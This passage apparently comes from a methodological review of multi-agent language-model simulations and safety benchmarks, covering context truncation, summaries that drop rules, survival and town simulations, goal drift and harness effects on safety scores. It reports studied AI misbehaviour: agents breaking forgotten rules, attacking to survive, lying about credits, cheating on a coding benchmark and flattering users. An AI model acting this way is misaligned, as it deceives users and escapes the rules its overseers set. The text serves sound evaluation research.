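It is less clear whether the result is a convention. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes that a group has a norm only if similar groups could have settled on something else. Driving on the right passes this test because other countries drive on the left. The paper cites follow-up work by Flint Ashery's group in which the outcome of the naming game became deterministic above a certain population size, so larger groups may fail the test. The reconstruction suggests that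 the wording of the prompt can also determine whether the experiment finds a norm by this definition. Groups of observers sometimes chose M and sometimes Q, while groups of players chose M in all 20 runs.

There is also evidence that the general pattern survives rewording. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites a study of language models arranged on a grid, in which new wording changed the numbers describing individual interactions but left the group's behaviour qualitatively similar. That fits the reconstruction, where groups converged in every version and the wording affected which name won and how quickly. These results support the claim that agents form conventions more strongly than they support claims about which convention will form.

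Testing many prompt wordings with enough runs would be expensive if every move required a model call. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses a cheaper method for the two-name game. It measures how likely a model is to choose each name after each possible history, then simulates populations from those probabilities for up to 100,000 rounds. The simulations closely matched groups of real model calls. If the probabilities were measured separately for each wording, the same method could compare observer, adviser and player prompts over thousands of runs instead of 20.

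## Context limits and memory in long-running simulations

In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, every agent received the full history, but over hundreds of turns a harness usually has to leave something out of the agent's context. If it leaves out the rules, agents will break rules they can no longer read, and the final count of violations will not distinguish them from agents that read the rules and ignored them.

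### How a harness shortens a history

The simplest way to keep a long simulation within the context limit is to delete the oldest messages first. Simulations often state the rules, the goal and the agent's character in the opening message, so these are deleted first. Many harnesses prevent this by keeping such text in the system prompt, which they never truncate.

A harness can also keep a fixed number of messages, whatever their length. This limit is easy to report, but how much time it covers depends on how much the agents talk. If Bo's harness on the island keeps the last ten messages, they may cover ten quiet rounds or only the latest argument.

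Commercial coding agents mostly summarise their context as it approaches the window's limit, a process known as compaction. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* lists Claude Code and Codex among the systems that do this. The harness prompts a model to summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Any details left out of the summary are lost, and these can be recent as well as old.

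With retrieval, the harness stores everything outside the prompt and inserts only the memories that match the situation or the agent's search. A memory that the search misses stays in storage but has no influence on that turn. A search for Cal's name might return the raid and miss the gift. Agents that have to request their memories may also fail to do so, as often happened with one small model in the peer-preservation replication.

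A bigger context window solves only part of the problem. *Slipstream* (2026) cites studies in which models became less accurate as their context grew, even though it still contained all the relevant information.

### A worked example of lost rules

Suppose a 50-turn simulation uses a context window of 8,000 tokens, the opening message with the rules takes up 500, and each turn adds 500. The window is full after 15 turns. If the harness removes the oldest text first, it deletes the rules on turn 16, and the agents play the last 35 turns without them.

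In general, the rules last for

k = ⌊(W − r) / c⌋ turns,

where W is the size of the window, r the length of the rules, c the number of tokens added per turn, and the brackets mean rounding down. If agents commit violations in a share p₁ of turns with the rules and p₀ without them, a study of N turns will report on average

(k·p₁ + (N − k)·p₀) / N.

If the rate is 2% during the 15 turns when the rules are in view and 30% during the other 35, the reported rate is (15 × 2% + 35 × 30%) / 50 = 21.6%, which describes neither condition. The reported rate also depends on the window size and the number of turns, which have nothing to do with the agents' dispositions. Doubling the window to 16,000 tokens keeps the rules in view for 31 turns and lowers the rate to 12.6%, while extending the study to 100 turns with the original window raises it to 25.8%.

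The same mechanism can distort a comparison between models. A terse model that adds 250 tokens per turn keeps the rules in context for 30 turns, so it would score 13.2% in the original setup. It would look much safer than a talkative model with the same violation rates with and without the rules. A graph over time would also be misleading, because violations would start low and climb steadily, as if the society had slowly become corrupt. To find the cause, researchers can log every prompt, mark the turns in which the rules were present and report the two rates separately.

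An agent that no longer has the rules in its context may still follow them, because the remaining history may show many turns of lawful behaviour that the model continues. The example assumes instead that the agent behaves as if it had never seen the rules.

### What happens when a rule disappears

Correcting a truncation error does not seem to have overturned any published safety finding. The closest case is an experiment in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) that deliberately removed a rule and then restored it.

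Chen's test sessions began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's final action, so the main result did not depend on a judge model. Across seven models, with 27 sessions per model in each condition, agents never took the prohibited action when they had the full history. They took it in 30% of sessions after the harness had summarised the history, and in 47% of sessions where no rule had been given.

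The test with the restored rule used one model, GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time with a summary that omitted it, and 0% of the time when the rule was put back into the same summary. The missing rule therefore caused the violations, rather than the length of the session or the summary format.

Chen also had three models continue from each other's summaries, with 15 sessions per combination.

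| Author of the summary | Violations with DeepSeek as agent | With GLM as agent | With Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed to break the rule very rarely in the main experiment because its own summaries usually kept it. Chen concludes that the summariser causes the failure, not the agent. In the first row, however, violation rates ranged from 33% to 93% across agents with the same summariser, which suggests that the agent matters too. Either way, when each model in a study summarises its own history, some of the measured differences in obedience may be differences in how well the summaries keep the rules.

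The violation rate depended heavily on how the harness shortened the context. It reached 38% when the harness dropped the oldest text and 26% when a model summarised it, but stayed at 0% when the harness kept the oldest turn along with the recent ones. Summarising also did not increase violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved.

The type of rule also mattered. Summarising raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for prohibitions that models tend to follow anyway, such as those on disclosing personal data. The worked example's jump from 2% to 30% is therefore more plausible for a simulated town's arbitrary local rules than for its ban on arson.

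Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for ordinary products. When the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied summaries under more realistic conditions. In one of its benchmarks, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no deriving the new program from the original. The first summary lost about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth lost about two, even though the summarising instructions explicitly asked for constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. Some of the increase between the first and tenth summaries may come from a changing mix of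 models, if the models that summarised most often also lost the most rules per summary.

Many agents in this benchmark cheated. Salle and colleagues found that the cheating began before the first summary, when the rules were still in the prompt, so missing rules did not start it. The cheating may even have led agents to leave the rules out of their notes, because an agent that is already cheating has little reason to copy them.

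Performance scores barely showed when summaries had lost information. For the two models with million-token context windows that summarised often enough to test, scores hardly changed with how often they summarised, since agents could reread their own files to see what they had built. Those files did not contain instructions about conduct. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of users' requirements about what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

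### The Sugarscape survival study

Sugarscape is a 1996 computer model in which agents move around a grid and compete for food. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) built a version with language models that could move, share energy, reproduce or attack. They report attack rates above 80% under extreme scarcity and conclude that models absorb survival instincts from human writing.

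The rules could not have dropped out of the agents' context in this simulation, because the harness sent them in a fixed system prompt at every step, along with a new message describing the agent's surroundings, energy and past attackers. The agents also had no rule against violence to forget, since the prompt told them they could "attack and kill other agents" nearby to get their energy.

Agents wrote themselves a note of up to 1,000 characters at each step and saw only their last three notes. Anything older was lost unless the agent had copied it into a newer note. In the scarcity test, two neighbouring agents began with 20 units of energy and no food. Staying still used one unit and moving used two, so without an attack or a gift an agent could last about 20 steps at most. An agreement to search for food together could easily have dropped out of memory before the end. Every condition used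 the same memory limit, so only a new condition with a longer memory could show whether the limit affected the attack rate.

The small number of trials is a clearer problem. The paper does not state the number, but the percentages are all multiples of one sixth, and the printed standard deviations match six trials per condition. GPT-4o's well-known 83.3% attack rate would then be five trials out of six, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%. No other model attacked that often. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50% of trials, and the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials.

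The result was also sensitive to wording. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, or one trial in six. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%, which reversed the order of the two models. With so few trials, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less because it no longer treated the threat as real, which would make the original attacks evidence of a genuine instinct. But the sentence might equally have changed which actions GPT-4o treated as good play. They found similar behaviour when the prompt said "attack" or "attack and eliminate" instead of "attack and kill".

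In a second test, agents had to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and were warned that anyone who stepped into it would die soon. GPT-4o complied in 33% of trials, compared with 100% when the path was safe. The instruction was in the system prompt, so forgetting cannot explain the drop. But an agent might reasonably have turned back because it expected to die before reaching the treasure. That expectation may have been correct, since GPT-4.1, which always complied, made less than half as much progress through the poison as on the safe path (6.7 against 14). A version in which the agent could deliver the treasure before dying would better test whether it puts survival above its task.

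### Emergence World

In 2026, the company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns, each with ten agents, for up to 15 days. The agents could talk, vote, write blogs, earn credits and commit crimes. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The most widely repeated figures come from the company's blog post, *Emergence World*. A paper with the same title (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail, including a second count by a judge model.

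| Town | Crimes in the blog post | Judge model's raw count | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 29 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 1,018 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 414 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 600 | 3 |

As in the Sugarscape study, the documented design rules out the simplest kind of truncation error. Every turn, the harness built a new system prompt with the agent's role, relationships, stored memories, needs and summaries of past events and conversations, then added recent conversations it had not yet summarised. The prompt also described violence as criminal and theft as illegal, and the descriptions of the tools for punching, stealing and arson repeated that these were crimes. Agents therefore saw the prohibitions on day 15 as well as on day 1, if the whole prompt reached the model.

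What agents remembered about each other is less clear. Akkil and colleagues do not explain when the harness summarised old events, which model wrote the summaries, or what happened if the prompt grew too long. They left the context window at each provider's default, so the limit may have differed between towns. If each town's own model also wrote the summaries, a Gemini agent and a Claude agent could have received quite different accounts of the same quarrel. The towns may therefore have differed in memory as well as in the model that made the decisions, though none of this shows that anything went wrong.

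The prompt gave mixed signals about crime. Each agent had a need for "influence", which it could satisfy by writing good blogs or by asserting "social dominance through physical interactions", with punching among the examples. The next sentence said physical violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool told agents to use it only if their character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues included these tools to create moral dilemmas. Every town had the same text, so the text alone cannot explain why the towns differed, but it may have increased crime in all of them. The models may also have interpreted it differently, some as a prohibition and others as an invitation to role-play.

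The official count covers successful punches, thefts and arson attacks. Towns that die early have less time to accumulate crimes, so Gemini's total of 683 looks far worse than Grok's 183. But Gemini's town lasted 15 days and Grok's about four, so each had roughly 46 crimes a day. Agents died when they ran out of energy or when the others voted to remove them, not through murder. They needed credits to recharge, so theft may have hastened the collapse of Grok's town. But the GPT-5-mini town also died out within a week, with almost no crime, because its agents neglected to keep themselves alive. The Grok model was a fast version with reasoning turned off, and Akkil and colleagues warn that flagship models might behave differently.

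The mixed town's total is uncertain. It is 352 crimes in the blog post, but the paper's table of crimes by agent adds up to 237. Both sources have the same figures for the Claude town, 332 votes on 58 proposals, which suggests that they describe the same runs and count crimes differently. The judge model's count of 600 is higher because it includes failed attempts, mentions of crimes and suspected lies. The 237 seems to include at least one act of intimidation, which the official definition excludes. One agent, Flora, has 28 arson attacks in the paper's table but 56 in its text. Failed attempts might explain the difference, but this isn't stated in the paper.

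The broad contrast between Gemini and Claude holds under any of these counts. But "no crimes" is a narrower result than it sounds. Agents in the Claude town told at least 18 lies that Akkil and colleagues could verify from the credit records, more than in any other town. Typically, an agent begging for credits claimed to have none when it still had some.

Emergence AI also reports that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town. The claim refers to three acts out of 8,168, all by one agent, Kade, against Flora, who had burned down Kade's home twice. In the Claude town, Kade had committed no crimes in 1,826 actions, but even at the mixed town's rate, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing none. The episode is better evidence of retaliation than of a general decline in standards.

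Another weakness in comparing the towns is that each model played only two or three of the ten roles in the mixed town, so its crime rate there also reflects those roles. Two Gemini agents committed 91% of the crimes, and one of them had the job of running experiments on other agents' behaviour.

Emergence AI ran each setup several times but published figures from only one "representative" run of each, without saying how many runs there were or how it chose that one. It reports that the towns' general character stayed the same across runs while the numbers varied. Each run is only one observation, even if it contains thousands of actions. Both publications disclaim causal conclusions about the models, but readers can easily miss this caveat when the numbers are quoted without the text. The most useful addition would be the crime and survival figures from every run.

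### Instructions that are present but ignored

Agents can also stray from instructions that remain in their prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this "goal drift" in a stock-trading simulation. The system prompt gave an agent a lasting goal, such as reducing a portfolio's carbon emissions, but instructed it to pursue profit first and then return to the lasting goal. Most of the four models did not fully return to it, especially after a long first phase. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adhered almost entirely to its goal through more than 90,000 tokens.

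Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the system prompt caused the drift by replacing the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift fell sharply in almost every case. They then kept the users' messages but replaced the agent's past replies with meaningless text, and drift grew with the number of such replies. The agents seemed to be continuing the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

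Newer models do much better on a related test, where the agent gets news reports and emails pressing it to abandon its goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model except the old GPT-4o-mini. But when newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests.

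In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt halfway through and left the model's earlier actions in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. A researcher who saw only the actions of the first two models might wrongly assume that the harness had failed to update the prompt.

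Unclear wording accounted for some of the drift. GPT-5-mini often left old investments untouched until the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. With that sentence added, it followed the goal consistently. As in the shutdown experiments, the agent had apparently read the instruction, but the wording left unclear what it covered.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) describes a stranger failure in much simpler simulations. Agents had to keep a quantity within a healthy range, harvest a resource sustainably or balance several goals, and they received the current figures and a written reward at every step. The agents often managed this well for a while, then began to maximise one quantity without limit. They usually did not recover, even when the reward text showed that more was harmful.

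Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that simple loss of context cannot explain this, because the failures began when the window was still far from full and followed a consistent pattern. An agent that had merely lost track would probably make errors in all directions. This argument against truncation is strong if the harness sent the whole history, but a harness can set its own limit well below the model's. The argument also does not show that the models had an underlying drive to maximise. Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose, as one possible explanation, that models start to imitate their own recent actions, much as Arike and colleagues suggested, so a chance run of similar actions could become a habit.

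The two kinds of failure need opposite changes to an agent's memory. If the rules have dropped out of the agent's context, a longer memory or a fixed reminder should help. If the agent is copying its own past behaviour, a longer record of that behaviour could make the copying worse, and deleting part of the record might help. Researchers can distinguish the two by restoring or repeating the rule without changing anything else, as Chen did, and then removing the agent's past actions while keeping the rule.

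### The fishing commons

GovSim is a long-running simulation whose results have held up well when other researchers repeated it. Five copies of a model share a resource, such as the fish in a lake, and decide how much to take each month. If they take too much, the stock collapses. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) found that all but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and that even the best model sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs.

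*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the results "to a large degree", including the advantage of larger models. It also found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. The low survival rates from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to newer models, although the original finding was sound for the models it covered.

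The replication used the original simulation environment, which is public. Its results are therefore good evidence that the original finding was not due to chance in a few runs, but weaker evidence that the finding would hold if the memory system or the way of building prompts were different.

Prompt wording affected how well agents managed the commons. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a version in which the harness tells agents, each time they choose a catch, that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount, so they do not have to work out this limit or remember it from an earlier discussion. Van Erven and colleagues found that older models benefited greatly from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied.

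## Answer options lost when a task is split among agents

A harness can keep information from an agent without truncating anything, by splitting a task among several model calls and giving each call only its own part. Gringras tested such a harness, called map-reduce, on six models and found that it lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. The harness had usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Restoring them recovered much of the loss in four of the five models on which this was tested.

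Gringras set out to measure how much harnesses change safety scores and found the fault by accident. The February 2026 post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* traces the project to a joint exercise by AI safety institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore. The institutes had run the same maths test on the same model and got different results because they parsed answers differently and set different token limits. A revised version of the paper appeared in October, and several of the February numbers and conclusions no longer hold.

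### A direct call and three harnesses

The study asked each model 2,617 questions from four sets. BBQ (800 questions) describes two people and asks something that invites a stereotype. In about half of its questions, the passage doesn't give enough information to decide, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. TruthfulQA (817) tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The sycophancy set (500) asks for the model's opinion after the user has revealed their own. A program scored these three sets by reading the letter the model chose. The last set combines XSTest and OR-Bench, with 375 harmless requests that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored those replies.

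Each model answered every question in four ways:

- A direct call sends the question once and records the answer.
- The ReAct harness lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt, and in about three-quarters of runs the model used none of them.
- The critic harness has a second copy of the model check the first copy's answer for bias, sycophancy, unsafe content and factual errors. The first copy may then revise its answer once.
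- The map-reduce harness has one call break the question into sub-questions. Other calls, the workers, answer these separately, and a final call combines their answers into a reply.

The models were Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2. Gringras excluded 2,696 of the 62,808 answers, leaving 60,112. Most were excluded because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered the 2,000 sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro.

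Gringras had preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. The plan set 2 percentage points as the largest difference that would count as negligible. Such a margin is needed because an ordinary significance test only checks whether a difference could be zero, and a small study may fail to rule out zero even when the difference is large. An equivalence test instead checks whether the whole confidence interval lies inside the margin.

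On average, models gave safe answers to 75.9% of questions with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the critic passed the equivalence test, since neither interval extended beyond a fall of 1.4 points. Both falls were also statistically significant, so these harnesses probably lower the average, but by very little.

The 7.3-point fall with map-reduce (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1) amounts to about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions, though a different mix of benchmarks would give a different number. The fall appeared in all 18 combinations of benchmark, model and rule for handling unreadable answers in the main multiverse analysis.

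### How the options disappeared

TruthfulQA scores fell the most, from 83.5% to 64.2%. Gringras had included the benchmark partly as a control and had predicted that no harness would affect it.

For example, a question in the style of BBQ might read: "A pensioner and a student both signed up for a computer course. Who had trouble logging in?" The options are (A) the pensioner, (B) the student and (C) not enough information. The passage doesn't include this information, so C is correct, and a model that receives the whole question will usually choose it.

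In the map-reduce harness, the first call might produce three sub-questions: what the passage says about each person, what usually causes trouble with logging in, and which groups tend to find computers difficult. Each worker receives only its own sub-question, so the one asked about groups has neither the passage nor option C, which allows that the answer may be unknown. It reasonably replies that older people report more difficulty on average.

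The final call receives the original question, its options and the workers' replies. One of those replies seems to favour the pensioner, so the model picks A and the program scores the answer as biased. Only the final call made a mistake, and the replies it received were misleading. In the real data, DeepSeek's rate of biased answers to ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 2.7% with direct calls to 28.9% with map-reduce.

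Gringras recorded every call in 150 map-reduce runs to find out what the workers had received. In 75 of them, the original question contained recognisable option markers, such as a letter in brackets. Only 8 of the 423 worker prompts contained any. Counting only the questions that had markers, roughly 4% of worker prompts kept them. Keywords from the benchmarks' general instructions reached every worker, so the harness was passing on the instructions but usually not the options.

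Gringras then changed the harness to add the answer options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them. Five models answered the same 200 questions, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA.

| Model | Safe answers, direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
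| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Together, the five models lost 173 safe answers under map-reduce and regained 103 when the answer options were restored. The share regained by each model is a rough estimate, and GPT-5.2's could be anywhere from 4% to 67%. Some of the recovery may also be due to the added note.

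The loss that remained after the options were restored is harder to interpret. In February, Gringras attributed 40% to 89% of the loss to the missing options and called the remaining 11% to 60% a genuine effect on alignment. The October version drops that division because the comparison can't separate the effects of format from those of reasoning. Other missing context could explain the remainder. In the invented question, a worker given the three options would still lack the passage, unless its sub-question repeated it.

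Two further tests narrow down the cause. Asking models to reason at length about an intact question changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered the same models' scores on the same questions by 5.5 to 30 points, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the loss. In the other test, three workers each received the full question and a final call combined their answers. With multiple choice, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100, the same number as with direct calls. With open-ended questions, they gave 837, compared with 843 with direct calls.

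The workers in this second test had the whole question, so the test removed both the splitting of the task and the change of format. It shows that extra calls do little harm when each call includes all the information needed. It does not prove the February post's claim that harness effects vanish once the answer format stays the same.

Few people give multiple-choice questions to a deployed agent, so the loss of answer options mainly affects benchmarks. But a user's request can contain other details a worker needs, such as a spending limit or a warning not to contact a client. A harness that splits up the request can lose these just as easily, with the same result as a summary that omits a rule. Gringras recommends checking what each worker receives, since the original prompt doesn't show it.

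### The same questions without options

If workers without answer options are in effect answering open questions, then how models score on open questions in general is relevant. Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions, both with answer options and as open questions.

| Questions | Number | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
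| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, a general knowledge test (control) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, scores were about 5 to 20 points higher without the answer options. This may partly be because models flatter users less when they answer in their own words, since a multiple-choice question puts the flattering answer in front of the model. But the scoring method also changed with the format. A program checked multiple-choice letters against the answer key, while a judge model scored open answers using instructions written for each benchmark.

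Suppose a model infers that the pensioner probably had trouble logging in, but also that the passage doesn't say so. With options, it must choose A or C, and the program marks the answer wrong or right. Without options, it can state both inferences, and the judge must decide whether to accept the hedged answer. If the judge is lenient, the score rises even though the model's inferences are the same. The gap in scores therefore combines any change in the model's answers with any difference between the two scorers, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

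The two controls, AI facts and general knowledge, are weaker evidence against a lenient judge than they seem. A judge that was lenient about everything should have raised both scores, and neither rose. But there were only ten questions about AI facts, and the confidence interval for the difference in that score runs from −16 to +15 points. The judge also had separate instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient about opinions and strict about facts. Part of the fall in the MMLU score came from three of the 50 open questions, which still referred to options that had been removed. Excluding them reduced the gap with direct calls from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

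Gringras also had 30 of the open BBQ answers audited and found no lenient verdicts. The February paper called this an expert manual audit, but the October version attributes it to a model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models being scored. Having people rescore the answers without knowing which model wrote them would be a stronger check.

Whatever its cause, the gap between formats can change a ranking. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 did best with answer options, scoring 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%. Without them, Opus came first with 75.0%, and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%. Each figure rests on only 70 questions, but such reversals are why Gringras recommends publishing both scores, which is sensible even if the judge accounts for part of the difference.

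### Averages that hide opposite movements

The sycophancy results from the main study show that an average can reveal little. Each percentage is the share of questions on which a model did not simply agree with the user.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
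| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The average moves by less than half a point because Llama's gain cancels Opus's loss. A company that read only the last row would conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy. If it then deployed Opus in that harness, users would get noticeably more flattery than Opus gave in the direct test.

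Gringras looked for a cause in the sub-questions, which mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions for 50.4% of the questions with Opus and 25.8% with Llama. When these details appeared, Opus avoided agreeing with the user 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% when they were absent. Perhaps Opus breaks up a task more thoroughly and so passes more of the user's views on to its workers. But the analysis was exploratory, and a model might agree more often on these questions even if the sub-questions left the details out.

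Llama's gain may not reflect better character either. An agent choosing at random between two options would resist half the time, so anything that made Llama's answers more erratic would raise its score from 11%. More erratic answers can't explain the result for Opus, which started close to 50% and fell.

The reassuring averages for ReAct and the critic also hide larger changes. The next table gives the change from direct calls in percentage points, counting only questions with a usable answer under both conditions.

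| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21 | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| Sycophancy | +0.28 | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63 | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.24 | −0.48 | +6.68 |

Only four of the twelve results pass the equivalence test individually: ReAct on the first three benchmarks and the critic on the last. The critic's average looks harmless because a gain on TruthfulQA offsets most of a loss on BBQ.

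That loss on BBQ came from questions where the passage gives the answer. Accuracy on these fell from 84.9% to 67.9% with the critic, while accuracy on ambiguous questions rose slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%. The critic is instructed to look for bias, and it seems to make the model avoid naming a person even when the passage names one. The loss is unrelated to missing options and does not show an increase in prejudice.

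A follow-up with 300 questions from each of BBQ and TruthfulQA supports this account. Gringras kept the number of calls the same and varied only how strongly the reviewing prompts warned about bias. Mild wording changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points in every model. The most aggressive wording lowered them in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Aggressive warnings about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six, by as much as 18.7 points for Llama. An apparent effect of a harness's structure can therefore come from a few sentences in its prompts. These results are descriptive because Gringras did not run the preregistered tests on them. The questions also came from the main study, although the plan had called for new ones.

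In the study, the choice of harness explained only 0.5% of the variance in whether an answer was safe, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The 0.5% is roughly the same 7-point fall in one condition out of four, expressed as a share of variance. A gap of a few points between averages explains very little of the variance in a yes-or-no outcome, even when the gap matters in practice. With 73.7% of answers safe overall, the total variance is 0.737 × 0.263, or about 0.194. The variance between the four averages, which range from 75.9% down to 68.6%, is about 0.0009, or a little under half a percent of the total.

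The benchmark's share is large because models passed about 91% of BBQ questions and 34% of sycophancy questions with direct calls, and the benchmarks define a safe answer differently. Neither share is much use to someone with a particular model and task. For example, DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points between its best and worst setups.

The small average effects are still good evidence against the general claim that putting a model in a harness makes it unsafe. Two common designs left the overall score almost unchanged, and map-reduce raised the score on the refusal benchmark. But small average effects don't justify relying on one overall score. Gringras estimated how consistently such a score would rank models across harnesses and benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.25 with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The February estimate was zero, and the post concluded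 that rankings "reverse completely" between benchmarks. The revised interval is too wide to support that conclusion or many others.

### Scoring errors and mislabelled questions

An earlier draft of the paper did not use a judge model for the refusal benchmark. It used a program that looked for keywords typical of refusals, contrary to the registered plan. The program tended to mistake a long, carefully explained refusal for partial compliance, and agents in elaborate harnesses write long answers. When Gringras compared the two methods on five exploratory findings, the keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of them:

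- Intermediate calls seemed to leak information in 39.3% of cases. The judge found leaks in 4.4%.
- DeepSeek seemed to become 14.2 points softer on borderline requests. According to the judge, it moved 3.6 points in the other direction.
- An apparent 28.6-point collapse in agreement disappeared entirely.
- Three supposedly distinct patterns of refusal remained distinct for clear-cut requests but not for borderline ones.

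The fifth finding, that map-reduce makes models refuse fewer harmless requests, held up, though the fall was 13.7 points instead of 15.3. In February, Gringras had counted this finding as an artefact too. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 94.7% of a sample of the judge's verdicts, which gives them some support. GPT-5.2 agreed with the judge less on this benchmark than on the others, so borderline refusals remain difficult to score by any method.

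In a more basic mistake, the first set of "sycophancy" questions came from the wrong category of a collection published by Anthropic. They asked about facts, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models, and a model can't flatter a user by answering that. Gringras replaced them with questions about opinions and kept the originals as the control on AI facts.

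Mislabeling the factual questions as sycophancy questions would have reversed a conclusion. Opus improved by 10.8 points on them with map-reduce, from 49.2% to 60.0%, which would have looked like stronger resistance to sycophancy. On the real sycophancy questions, it lost 16.8 points. No statistical check would have caught the mislabeling, because the scores were accurate. Somebody had to read the questions to see that they didn't test sycophancy.

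The small tests of commercial agent frameworks, with 50 questions per setup, produced two more false results. CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK appeared to differ by 48 points on AI facts. The program that extracted answers searched for a single capital letter, so in replies beginning "I can determine that" it took the word "I" as the chosen option. The bug affected the two frameworks very differently because one encouraged long replies and the other encouraged one-letter answers. Limiting the search to valid letters reduced the gap to 15 points.

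In the same tests, the code that loaded the BBQ questions left out the answer options. No model chose "unknown" because it wasn't offered, and the results looked like a large increase in bias. Gringras had accidentally reproduced the map-reduce harness's fault in a more complete form, and found it by reading the prompts the models received.

In the main study, the program took the last valid answer in each reply. This rule raised Llama's BBQ score in one condition from 76.7% to 93.0%, because Llama tends to discuss several options before settling on one. With map-reduce, the program could not read 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers and counted them as unsafe, compared with 0.3% for direct calls. Excluding unreadable answers reduces Opus's loss on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7.

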